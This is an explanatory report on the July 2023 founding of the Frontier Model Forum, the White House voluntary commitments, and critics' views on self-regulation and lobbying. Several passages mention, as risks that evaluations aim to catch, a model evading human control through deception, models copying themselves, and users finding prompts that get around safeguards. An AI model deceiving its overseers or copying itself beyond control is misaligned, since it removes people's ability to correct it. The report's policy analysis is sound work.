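# The Frontier Model Forum: Its Founding Announcement of July 2023 and What Followed

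## Before the announcement: the White House commitments of July 2023

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body that works on the safety and security of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission* page, member companies fund it through fees, and it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations.

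Five days before the announcement, the same four companies had promised the White House that they would set up or join a body of roughly this kind.

### The four companies in mid-2023

Google and Microsoft were already among the world's largest technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were much younger, and their main business was building large AI models. OpenAI, which had made the chatbot ChatGPT and the model GPT-4, was a capped-profit company, meaning that it limited its investors' returns, and a non-profit governed it. Anthropic made a rival chatbot, Claude. Its founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic in 2021, as ABC News reported in *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*.

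Each of the two young companies depended on a large one for money and computing power. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, remained OpenAI's only cloud provider. Teams from OpenAI and Microsoft also met regularly to compare lessons about using powerful AI systems safely, and the Forum would later propose a similar exchange among all four companies.

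Google's tie to Anthropic was newer and smaller. In *Fortune* that February, Mollman (2023) cited a *Financial Times* figure of $300 million for a stake of about 10%. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites a later *Wall Street Journal* figure of $550 million for Google's investment from earlier in 2023. The larger sum may include money that arrived after February. The report's totals of $13.75 billion for Microsoft in OpenAI and $2.55 billion for Google in Anthropic include later funding, so they overstate what had been invested by July 2023.

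The four founding companies were competitors, but they also formed two pairs, each an investor and a company it had funded. Their agreement therefore represented a narrower consensus than one among four unconnected firms would have.

### How "frontier model" entered policy language

In mid-2023, policy researchers were using the word "frontier" to express a worry that the next generation of AI models might be dangerous in ways that existing models were not. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, the same month as the Forum's announcement, defined the term and proposed a regulatory programme based on it. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a first-page note stated that authorship did not imply endorsement by their employers. They thanked several people for feedback, including Chris Meserole, who later became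 the Forum's executive director.

They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns from very broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous models included one that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and one that evades human control through deception.

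The word "could" is important because Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models then in use had such capabilities. But nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first to have them, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. As a first rough marker, they suggested the amount of computation used in training and mentioned 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any developer had used before. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put into a regulation.

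The term "frontier AI" remained loosely defined. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology from the Institute for Law & AI, lists it with "foundation model" and "generative AI" among labels that people often use interchangeably. The White House and then the Forum would differ on which models it covered.

Most existing proposals regulated AI by its setting, with special rules for, say, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues singled out these models because they thought that approach would miss part of the danger. Particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and users go on discovering new ones after release, sometimes just by asking the model to reason step by step. Safeguards are also unreliable, since users keep finding prompts that get around them. Models can also spread beyond the people given access to them. In February 2023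 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make a model work), and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

The safety standards they proposed relied heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. They wanted two kinds. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator picks an unwanted behaviour, such as helping to design a chemical weapon, and tries to draw it out of the model. A test of controllability measures how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends, including whether it makes things up and whether it still refuses a harmful request when someone tries hard to get around the refusal. What counts as dangerous depends on a baseline. A model that repeats instructions for a weapon adds little risk if those instructions are already easy to find.

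Much of this testing takes the form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm or fail. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, described it to clients as simulating attacks and misuse to work out how to prevent them. Anderljung and colleagues described the methods in 2023 as improvised and at an early stage, and wanted tests that gave consistent results across models and relied less on the evaluator's judgement. They also wanted outside experts to do some of the testing, with enough access, time and money, because shallow testing can give false reassurance.

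The paper recommended that governments run a process for writing safety standards, involving academics and consumer representatives as well as developers. Governments should also find out what the companies were building, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make sure that companies complied, they could give an authority the power to impose penalties or, for the riskiest activities, require licences to release a frontier model and possibly even to develop one. But the paper cautioned that licensing could be excessive for the models of the day, and that rules written too early might lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

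"Frontier AI Regulation" asked companies to assess risks, allow outside scrutiny, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and continue monitoring after release. Developers could start piloting such practices at once with academics and civil society, and the best of them might grow into formal standards. The paper described self-regulation as "an important first step" that would fall short without government intervention. It included a role for industry bodies in assessing whether companies complied with the standards, which is much more demanding than exchanging good practice.

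### From the May meeting to the July commitments

The Biden administration had been dealing with the four companies that would announce the Forum since the spring. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, invited their chief executives to "a frank discussion of the risks we each see", in a letter obtained by Axios (*Top AI CEOs will meet at White House*, 2023). On 4 May 2023, twelve weeks before the Forum was announced, Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and President Biden dropped by.

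The White House (2023) listed three main subjects of the meeting: openness with policymakers and the public about AI systems, ways to check that the systems are safe and effective, and protection against attack. All three reappeared in the July commitments. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) said that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. She also raised the prospect of new regulation and legislation, and looked forward to follow-up "in the weeks to come".

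A second meeting, on cybersecurity, took place at the companies' request. In June Biden met AI experts in San Francisco. Then on 21 July the president brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a start-up), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet for the day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), gave a short form of what they had agreed to. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and it contains eight commitments:

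1. Red-team new models, inside the company and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
2. Work toward sharing information among companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and against insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report weaknesses.
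5. Build tools, such as watermarks, that let users tell whether audio or visual content comes from AI.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Build and release frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges.

Eight more companies made voluntary commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

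The first commitment put concerns from the debate over frontier AI into official language. Red-teamers were to examine whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, how much it helps with cyberattacks, what it can do when it can use tools or control physical systems, and whether it can copy itself. They were also to examine bias and discrimination. But the companies did not agree on a common set of tests, as WilmerHale pointed out, so each could meet the commitment in its own way.

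The commitments were voluntary. WilmerHale found them broadly worded and without any enforcement mechanism, but still called them the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI. The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations and said new laws would be necessary. It was already drafting an executive order.

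The commitments were narrower than most summaries suggested. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The commitments on red-teaming and public reports therefore did not cover any model available to the public on the day of the announcement. The White House defined the frontier only by whether a model was more powerful than its predecessors, rather than by whether it might be dangerous, as Anderljung and colleagues did in the July paper. The White House test is easier to apply but less informative about risk.

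The commitments had gaps even for the models they covered. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not said how they would decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. The companies also had not said what they would do after a bad red-teaming result, so one could test a model thoroughly, find a serious problem and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

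### "A forum or mechanism"

The Forum's most direct antecedent is in commitment 2. The commitment's heading mentions only working toward information sharing, but in the paragraph below it the companies pledged to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The text gave one existing example of such a standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance that the US standards institute NIST had issued that January. It also allowed for future standards on red-teaming, safety and societal risks.

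The body could also help companies share information about advances in frontier capabilities and emerging threats, such as new ways to get around safeguards, and help set up technical working groups on urgent problems. The companies were to engage closely in this work with governments, including that of the United States, and with civil society and academia, "as appropriate".

The companies committed to establishing or joining a body, so joining an existing organisation would have been enough. The text mostly described what that body "can" do, rather than what it must do. It set no deadline or minimum membership, and it did not require the body to publish anything or give outsiders a vote. It also did not mention checking whether members kept to the standards they adopted, the one task that Anderljung and colleagues had picked out for an industry body. However, this promise did not concern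 particular models, so on a plain reading the companies could not put it off until they had something stronger than GPT-4 to release.

Rivals that exchange information and agree on common practices can risk violating antitrust law, and researchers had worried that this would hold back cooperation on safety. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might ease that concern.

Commitment 8, headed "Develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", gives climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats as examples. The companies also agreed to support education and training so that students and workers could prosper from AI. Unlike the promises on testing and security, Commitment 8 called for more of what the companies were already doing. The Forum's fourth objective would closely resemble this commitment.

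Few readers of the coverage would have learned that a new body might be formed. The White House fact sheet reduced commitment 2 to sharing information and best practices, and WilmerHale's client summary also left out the forum. As of 25 July 2023, four days after the White House event, the seven companies had not yet named a body to fulfil their promise.

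## What the four companies announced on 26 July 2023

On 26 July, five days after the White House event, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In a joint announcement of about a thousand words, they described its purpose, who could join and what it would do in its first year.

### One text in four versions

Each company published the text on its own website, with small differences. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* has only a one-line editor's note before the text. Anthropic (2023) issued a PDF press release with four summary points at the top and press contacts for all four companies at the bottom. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) has the same summary points but adds an introductory sentence, which mentions research, best practices and information sharing but omits the Forum's fourth objective, on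 society's greatest challenges. Microsoft used its policy blog, On the Issues. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum* preserves the opening of that post, which puts Microsoft first in the summary and otherwise differs by a few words.

The most noticeable difference is in a quotation from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. In the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI versions, Walker ends by saying that everyone will need to work together for AI to benefit everyone. In *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, a reprint that follows Microsoft's wording, he instead calls engagement by "companies, governments and civil society" essential. DailyAI's *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a launch-day report that drew on Microsoft's post, also has this second wording, so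 the wording probably came from Microsoft.

None of this changes what the companies promised, but the summary points make the Forum sound easier to join than it was. They welcome any organisation that is developing frontier models and is willing to collaborate, while the full text requires more than that.

### Objectives and first-year work

The companies gave the Forum four core objectives:

1. Advance AI safety research, in order to promote responsible development, minimise risks and make independent, standardised evaluations possible.
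2. Identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and help the public understand the technology.
3. Exchange what is known about trust and safety risks with governments, researchers, civil society and other companies.
4. Support applications that help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The companies planned to work on best practices, safety research and information sharing over the coming year. These areas match the first three objectives fairly well. The companies planned no work on the fourth objective, which the Frontier Model Forum's later list replaces with information sharing.

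On best practices, the companies said the Forum would promote the exchange of knowledge among industry, governments, civil society and academia, with a focus on safety standards and practices to address "a wide range of potential risks". They did not name any of these risks. The White House commitments had listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. In the joint text, the companies mentioned cyber threats only as a problem that AI could help solve.

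The research plans were more specific. The Forum would identify the most important open questions in AI safety and coordinate research in six fields:

- **Adversarial robustness:** keeping a model reliable when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail.
- **Mechanistic interpretability:** working out from a model's internal computations how it arrives at its answers.
- **Scalable oversight:** finding ways for people to supervise a model on tasks that are too difficult or too numerous for them to check directly.
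- **Independent research access:** letting researchers outside the companies study the models.
- **Emergent behaviours:** studying abilities and habits that appear as models grow, without anyone having trained for them.
- **Anomaly detection:** noticing when a model receives unusual inputs or behaves in an unusual way.

Independent research access differs from the other items because research alone cannot provide it. Only the companies could open their models to outsiders, and they offered to coordinate work on access but did not promise to grant it.

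The Forum would initially focus on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models). This was the closest the announcement came to a concrete product. Under the White House commitments, each company chose its own tests. A shared library could have helped with this weakness by letting outsiders test several models in the same way. But the companies did not promise to run the library's tests on their own models or to publish the scores. They also did not discuss the drawbacks of publishing tests. A benchmark becomes less informative once developers train on its questions, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon might be useful to someone building one.

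The companies wanted "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and "relevant stakeholders", a group they did not define. They based this on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and only then publishes the details. The practice suits AI in some ways, because a prompt that gets around the safeguards on one company's model may well work on a competitor's. A private warning gives the competitor a chance to respond before the prompt spreads.

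It suits AI less well when the discovery is a dangerous ability. A software maker can usually send every user a repair for a flaw. Developers have no equally dependable way to remove an ability from a trained model, and they cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Somebody would therefore have to decide what to disclose, to whom and when, even if no repair was coming, and the companies left those decisions for later.

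### What the executives stressed

One executive from each company was quoted. Walker spoke of sharing technical expertise. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, most emphasized the companies' own duties, saying that those who create AI must ensure it is safe, secure and "under human control". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that advanced AI "requires oversight and governance", and that the companies building the most powerful models needed to agree on safety practices quickly. Dario Amodei, the only chief executive of the four, expected the Forum to play "a vital role" in coordinating best practices and sharing research.

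Makanju did not say who should provide oversight, and none of the four mentioned legislation. Five days earlier, in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, she had presented the White House commitments as a contribution to the debate over new laws for highly capable AI.

### Who could join

The companies opened membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, demonstrated "strong commitment to frontier model safety, including through technical and institutional approaches", and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work, for instance by taking part in joint projects.

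The first criterion depends on what a frontier model is. The companies defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The requirement of variety is easy to apply and excludes narrow systems, which Anderljung and colleagues had also excluded. The requirement to exceed existing models is much harder to understand.

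On a literal reading, no model on the market was a frontier model, because none could exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 since March 2023, for example, and by July it was among the most advanced models in existence. To qualify, it would have had to exceed the capabilities of a group that included itself. Applicants also had to deploy a frontier model, but deploying a model makes it an existing one, so no company, including the founders, could meet the criterion for longer than the moment of release.

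The companies clearly did not intend this, but the more sensible readings also have problems. If "currently" means July 2023, a frontier model is anything more capable than the best models of that month. GPT-4 still does not qualify, and the test becomes easier to pass every year as ordinary models improve. If each model is instead compared with those that came before it, GPT-4 qualifies, but an equally capable model built a few months later would not. That is a strange result for a safety body, because the two models would be about equally dangerous.

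People later used the term "frontier model" in different ways. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) described frontier models as ones still in development that "will exceed" existing capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) also uses the future tense. But Microsoft (2023), in an October submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit, counted GPT-4 among "several frontier models" that it had reviewed with OpenAI before release.

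The White House commitments had a similar forward-looking scope, which the companies may have borrowed. It suits the commitments, which are promises about models that companies have yet to release, better than a membership test, which has to be based on what an applicant has already built. Even the White House soon changed its wording, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The version that eight more companies signed in September 2023 covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, rather than the best in the industry, so a company behind the leaders could no longer escape the commitments by staying behind.

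The Forum's definition also did not specify a benchmark or an amount of training computation, so people who disagreed about whether a model was ahead of existing ones had no agreed way to settle the question. It did not mention danger, which was central to the definition Anderljung and colleagues had proposed.

Even with a better definition, it is not obvious that Microsoft met the first criterion. In its October submission, Microsoft described itself as deploying frontier models at scale and OpenAI as leading their development. It described highly capable foundation models that "may be trained by Microsoft" as a future possibility. As a founder, Microsoft did not have to apply, but an outside company selling another developer's frontier model might have struggled to join.

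The announcement did not specify how a company could meet the second criterion, a strong commitment to safety, or who would judge whether it had. A safety team, a published policy or a record of delaying risky releases might each have counted. Since the founding companies were going to write the charter and set up the executive board, they or people they chose would presumably decide which of their competitors qualified.

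### The promised governance

The companies announced the Forum before they had set up its organisation. They expected to create an advisory board "over the coming months". The board, "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. The founding companies would also arrange a charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead these efforts. They did not give a budget, or say how large either board would be or who would sit on it. Judging by the names, the executive board would hold the power and the advisory board would only advise.

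They also planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" on the design of the Forum. They had already chosen its objectives, membership criteria and first year of work, so the consultation could mostly affect its internal arrangements. *Our purpose*, an early page on the Forum's website, repeats most of this passage but changes "design" to "work", which makes it less clear that the consultation would cover even those arrangements.

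The companies hoped to support three government efforts: the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large industrial democracies and the EU were discussing rules for advanced AI; work on AI risks and standards by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. They promised only to "explore ways" of collaborating with the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and campaign groups, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces benchmarks. Both organisations' work overlapped with the Forum's plans. The companies did not mention NIST, whose risk framework was the only example the White House gave of a shared standard.

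### Comparison with the White House commitments

The joint text does not mention the White House commitments. The companies came closest by crediting the US government and several others with important contributions to AI guardrails. The connection between the two documents is therefore an inference from their timing and wording, though the wording is strong evidence.

| White House commitment | Counterpart in the joint text |
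|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partial: shared evaluations and benchmarks, but no red-teaming and no promise by members to test their own models |
| 2. Information sharing, and a forum for shared standards | Close: two of the three work areas |
| 3. Security of model weights | None |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | Slight: research access and responsible disclosure, but no bounties or prizes |
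| 5. Watermarks and similar tools | None |
| 6. Public reports on each major new model | None, beyond a general aim of helping the public understand AI |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Partial: safety research, but nothing on bias, discrimination or privacy |
| 8. Help with society's greatest challenges | Close: the fourth objective |

The Forum's fourth objective matches commitment 8 almost word for word. It ends with the same 23 words as the White House's sentence on the subject, including all three examples. The second objective also takes wording from commitment 8. The White House text describes companies helping citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology", and the joint text uses the same phrase but replaces "citizens" with "the public".

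Commitment 2 is the more important match because it contained the promise to establish or join a forum. At the White House, the companies had promised a body through which they would "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards. In the joint announcement, the Forum identifies and promotes best practices and supports standards, but its members do not commit to adopting any. The White House text also mentioned technical working groups on urgent problems, whereas the only working group in the announcement was for setting up the Forum itself.

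Readers noticed the resemblance at the time. Silicon Republic described the commitments as "not too different" from the Forum's objectives, and Ee and O'Brien thought the Forum lent weight to the commitments. The companies themselves linked the two that October. Microsoft listed the Forum under information sharing in a document about how it was carrying out its commitments. OpenAI (2023) reported that since making the commitments it had started a working group within the Forum on confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities. In a joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the four companies presented the new AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, as part of fulfilling commitment 4, their pledge on outside discovery of weaknesses. The July text had contained hardly anything corresponding to that pledge. None of these statements explicitly identifies the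 Forum as the promised "forum or mechanism".

The Forum was also not the only body a company could join to meet the commitment. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Every company passed the indicator for belonging to a forum or mechanism, because every one had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven passed a stricter indicator, for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely through the Frontier Model Forum. This is some evidence that the Forum offered something the consortium did not.

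The same study found that the Forum's six members at the time had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, because two of the six, Amazon and Meta, had joined only in May 2024, and all six had been among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The scores also measure what companies disclosed, so a company that did good work in private would have scored badly.

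### What the text left out

Wang and colleagues criticised the White House commitments for having no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them. An industry body could have provided monitoring and penalties, for example by requiring outside audits and suspending members that broke an agreed rule. The joint text includes neither measure and sets no grounds for expulsion. Companies had to show a strong commitment to safety to join, but the founders did not say what would happen if that commitment later weakened.

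The announcement also created no binding duties. Nearly all of its promises are about what the Forum would do, rather than what Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI would do with their own models. In that respect it is weaker than the White House commitments, in which each company at least promised to test its future models and report on them. Under the joint text, a member could run a test from the planned library, find that its new model gave real help with making a biological weapon, and release the model anyway without breaking any promise. It would not even have to warn the other members, because the companies promised to build channels for sharing information but did not promise to use them.

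The announcement also set few deadlines. The companies planned to consult in the coming weeks, set up the advisory board in the coming months and work on the three areas over the coming year. They gave no date for the library, the charter or the first set of best practices, so in July 2024 an outsider could have checked whether the Forum had been active in each area but could not have called any particular document late.

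The announcement also does not mention lobbying, though an OpenAI spokesperson said the same day that the Forum would not lobby governments (Mehta and Dastin, 2023, *AI industry leaders create forum to regulate big machine learnings models*).

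## How the announcement was received: self-regulation, lobbying and absent companies

Several journalists treated the Forum as a kind of regulator, although the companies had offered only research, best practices and channels for information, and the Forum had no rules to enforce. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it "mostly symbolic" for the time being because no government could enforce its rules. A week after the launch, Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) called it the companies' "own regulatory body". Some critics were therefore attacking a claim the companies had not made, though the lack of rules does not reflect well on the Forum either.

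### Self-regulation and the prospect of law

The most common suspicion was that the companies wanted to look responsible so that governments would leave them alone. The timing fitted this suspicion, as CNN (2023) described the launch as part of a move towards voluntary guardrails before an expected autumn push for binding laws in the United States and the European Union. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* repeated the charge from the *Financial Times*, which had spoken to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender said regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people and can constrain the companies.

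In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin (2023), then head of public policy at Mozilla, wrote that technology companies had spent decades ignoring rules they had written for themselves. Griffin argued that without penalties or a watchdog, the promise of AI safety was "nothing more than a handshake agreement". Griffin gave no examples of the broken promises, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, competes with Google and Microsoft, but the point about penalties still holds.

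Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, was more concerned with incentives. AI executives often argue that only people who build these models know enough to regulate them. Chowdhury told Marketplace that this was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change, since they may well have the knowledge but also have a product to sell.

Chowdhury preferred something closer to Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of about 20 researchers and advocates who rule on content moderation. A trust pays the panel and chooses its members, so Meta does not control the money. The panel's decisions are enforceable, while the Forum's planned advisory board would only advise. Member companies fund the Forum, and the Forum says their representatives also make up its operating board.

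Some leaders of the founding companies were publicly asking for regulation, which is the best reply to the charge that they hoped to avoid it. Altman had invited "regulatory interventions" when he testified to Congress in May. CNN reported that on 25 July, the day before the launch, Amodei warned senators that within two or three years AI could help people without specialist knowledge build biological weapons. He would have been unlikely to tell them this if he wanted them not to act. In the joint announcement, the companies also offered to support three government initiatives.

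But those three initiatives were mainly producing principles and voluntary guidance. The companies endorsed no particular law, not even the EU legislation that CNN thought might be final that year. A company can also ask for regulation while trying to shape what it covers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, said that August that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with "a qualifier", such as a capability threshold, that exempted everything it was already selling. West was talking about OpenAI's statements in general, but her description also fits the Forum's definition of a frontier model, which, read literally, covered nothing on the market.

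On 10 August the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance". Accountable Tech (2023) presented it as an "antidote to self-regulation" and wanted policymakers to adopt enforceable rules.

Existing laws did not depend on the companies' goodwill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited an April speech in which Federal Trade Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said that US law on unfair and deceptive practices already applied to AI. The commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI in July, and joining the Forum did not protect the company from it.

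The dispute was therefore about new laws, and the July announcement cannot settle it, because a company could have signed the text whether it sincerely wanted regulation or wanted to delay it. How each founding company responded to specific bills would be much better evidence.

### Whether the Forum was a lobby

In a *Fortune* article published on launch day, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Confino wrote that the companies were forming a trade organisation to craft new regulations and policies, which goes further than their joint announcement.

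Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who had written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to approach the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it". They would need its help because outsiders never know as much about a model as the people who chose its training data and built it. But lawmakers have the power to make the rules, and Fagan thought it was their job, not the companies', to prevent undue influence.

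An OpenAI spokesperson said the same day that the Forum would not lobby, and the Forum now states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". Its tax status under section 501(c)(6) does not require this. The section covers business leagues, according to the IRS, the US tax authority. A business league must work to improve conditions for a whole line of business, and it may lobby as long as the lobbying is relevant to its purpose.

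A business league is allowed to have lobbying as its only activity, according to older guidance from the IRS (2006). Charities under section 501(c)(3), by contrast, may do only limited lobbying (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A business league that lobbies may have to tell its members what share of their dues paid for it, or else pay a tax on the spending.

The Forum abstains from lobbying by choice, and its members' representatives, who oversee it, could presumably change that policy. Its denial that it lobbies is still useful, because outsiders can check it against the disclosures that US law requires for much paid federal lobbying.

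The members' own lobbying is a bigger problem for the Forum's reply. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in Washington for years before 2023. Their lobbyists could present a Forum paper to a legislator as the industry's agreed technical view without involving the Forum's staff. By Fagan's broad definition, writing such a paper for policymakers might itself count as lobbying, and the companies had said they hoped the Forum would "feed into" government initiatives.

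Still, these companies would have lobbied without the Forum. To show that it increased their influence, a critic would need evidence that it helped them reach a common position they would not otherwise have reached, or that officials trusted its papers more than those from a single company. Nobody could have had such evidence in July 2023, before the Forum had published anything.

### Future models and present harms

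Bender also objected to the subject the companies had chosen. According to PYMNTS, she argued that the fear that "machines will come alive and take over" distracts people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. Kate Devlin, who lectures on AI at King's College London, welcomed the sentiments behind the Forum but noted, according to DailyAI, that the companies had concentrated on technical approaches, when responsible development also has a social side. The joint text supports her point, since all six research fields it lists are about models rather than the people they affect.

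However, Bender's description does not fit the founders' most public worries. Amodei's testimony was about people misusing AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology, which can happen without a machine coming alive.

There is also a practical case for a narrow remit. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by researchers at a Washington think tank, appeared two days before the Forum's launch. Tim Fist pointed out there that the seven signatories to the White House commitments included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems, which made a voluntary agreement among them meaningful. Fist thought narrower AI systems needed regulation too, but far more organisations can build those, and getting voluntary commitments from all the relevant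 ones would be nearly impossible. The same reasoning applies to the Forum, whose four companies can plausibly agree on how to test the successors to GPT-4 but cannot agree on behalf of every employer that uses software to screen job applicants.

It is also hard to see why Bender would have wanted the Forum to take on data theft and surveillance, since critics made those complaints about large technology companies themselves and Bender wanted governments to deal with the complaints. The stronger version of the objection is that legislators who spend their time on hypothetical bioweapons have less time for privacy law. That could be true, but Bender's brief remarks offered no evidence of it.

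People can also be concerned about frontier models without supporting self-regulation. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within days. Some of the people who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" later discussed the crisis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They still expected many of the coming challenges to arise from the most capable models, but they thought the turmoil had highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation.

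The companies left the Forum's scope fairly open when they announced it in July 2023. It now focuses mainly on severe threats, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Critics called the Forum narrow early on, and that description is more accurate now than it was then.

### Standards for rivals, and the missing companies

Griffin saw the large companies' efforts as "attempts to monopolize markets". A standard could have that effect even if the companies that wrote it meant well. If the members agreed that good practice requires three months of outside testing before a release, Google could absorb the cost, but a start-up with one product might run out of money. The start-up could ignore the standard while it was voluntary, but would have to comply if a regulator without much expertise of its own copied it into law.

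At least one supporter hoped for something very similar. The joint text by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A commenter there predicted that the new body would be most useful for showing which tests and standards several developers could manage, so that governments could quickly require them of everyone. In July 2023 there were no standards to examine, so it was too early to tell whether they would be based on the danger, which would protect the public, or on the members' convenience, which would protect the incumbents.

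Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House commitments but were not among the Forum's founders. Ee and O'Brien did not know whether the three would join, and suggested that the companies could still share information on a more limited or ad hoc basis. Harrison Dupré also noted the absence of xAI, Elon Musk's new company, which had not signed the commitments either. The founders did not explain these absences in their joint text. Meta may have declined to join, failed to meet the membership criteria or never been invited.

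Meta's absence mattered most because of how it released its models. It had made the weights of Llama 2 available for download the week before the launch, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day, as Paul Scharre noted in the CNAS commentary. Fist added in the same commentary that many of the White House commitments become much less valuable if developers may release frontier models this way. A group of companies that mostly kept their weights private could write standards that left out one of the hardest cases. They might also treat their own way of releasing models as the safe one, which would suit them commercially.

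According to DailyAI, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, saw a "practically zero" chance that "diehard competitors" would find a useful solution and get it adopted everywhere, for both open and closed models. The Forum could still do some good without meeting that demanding test.

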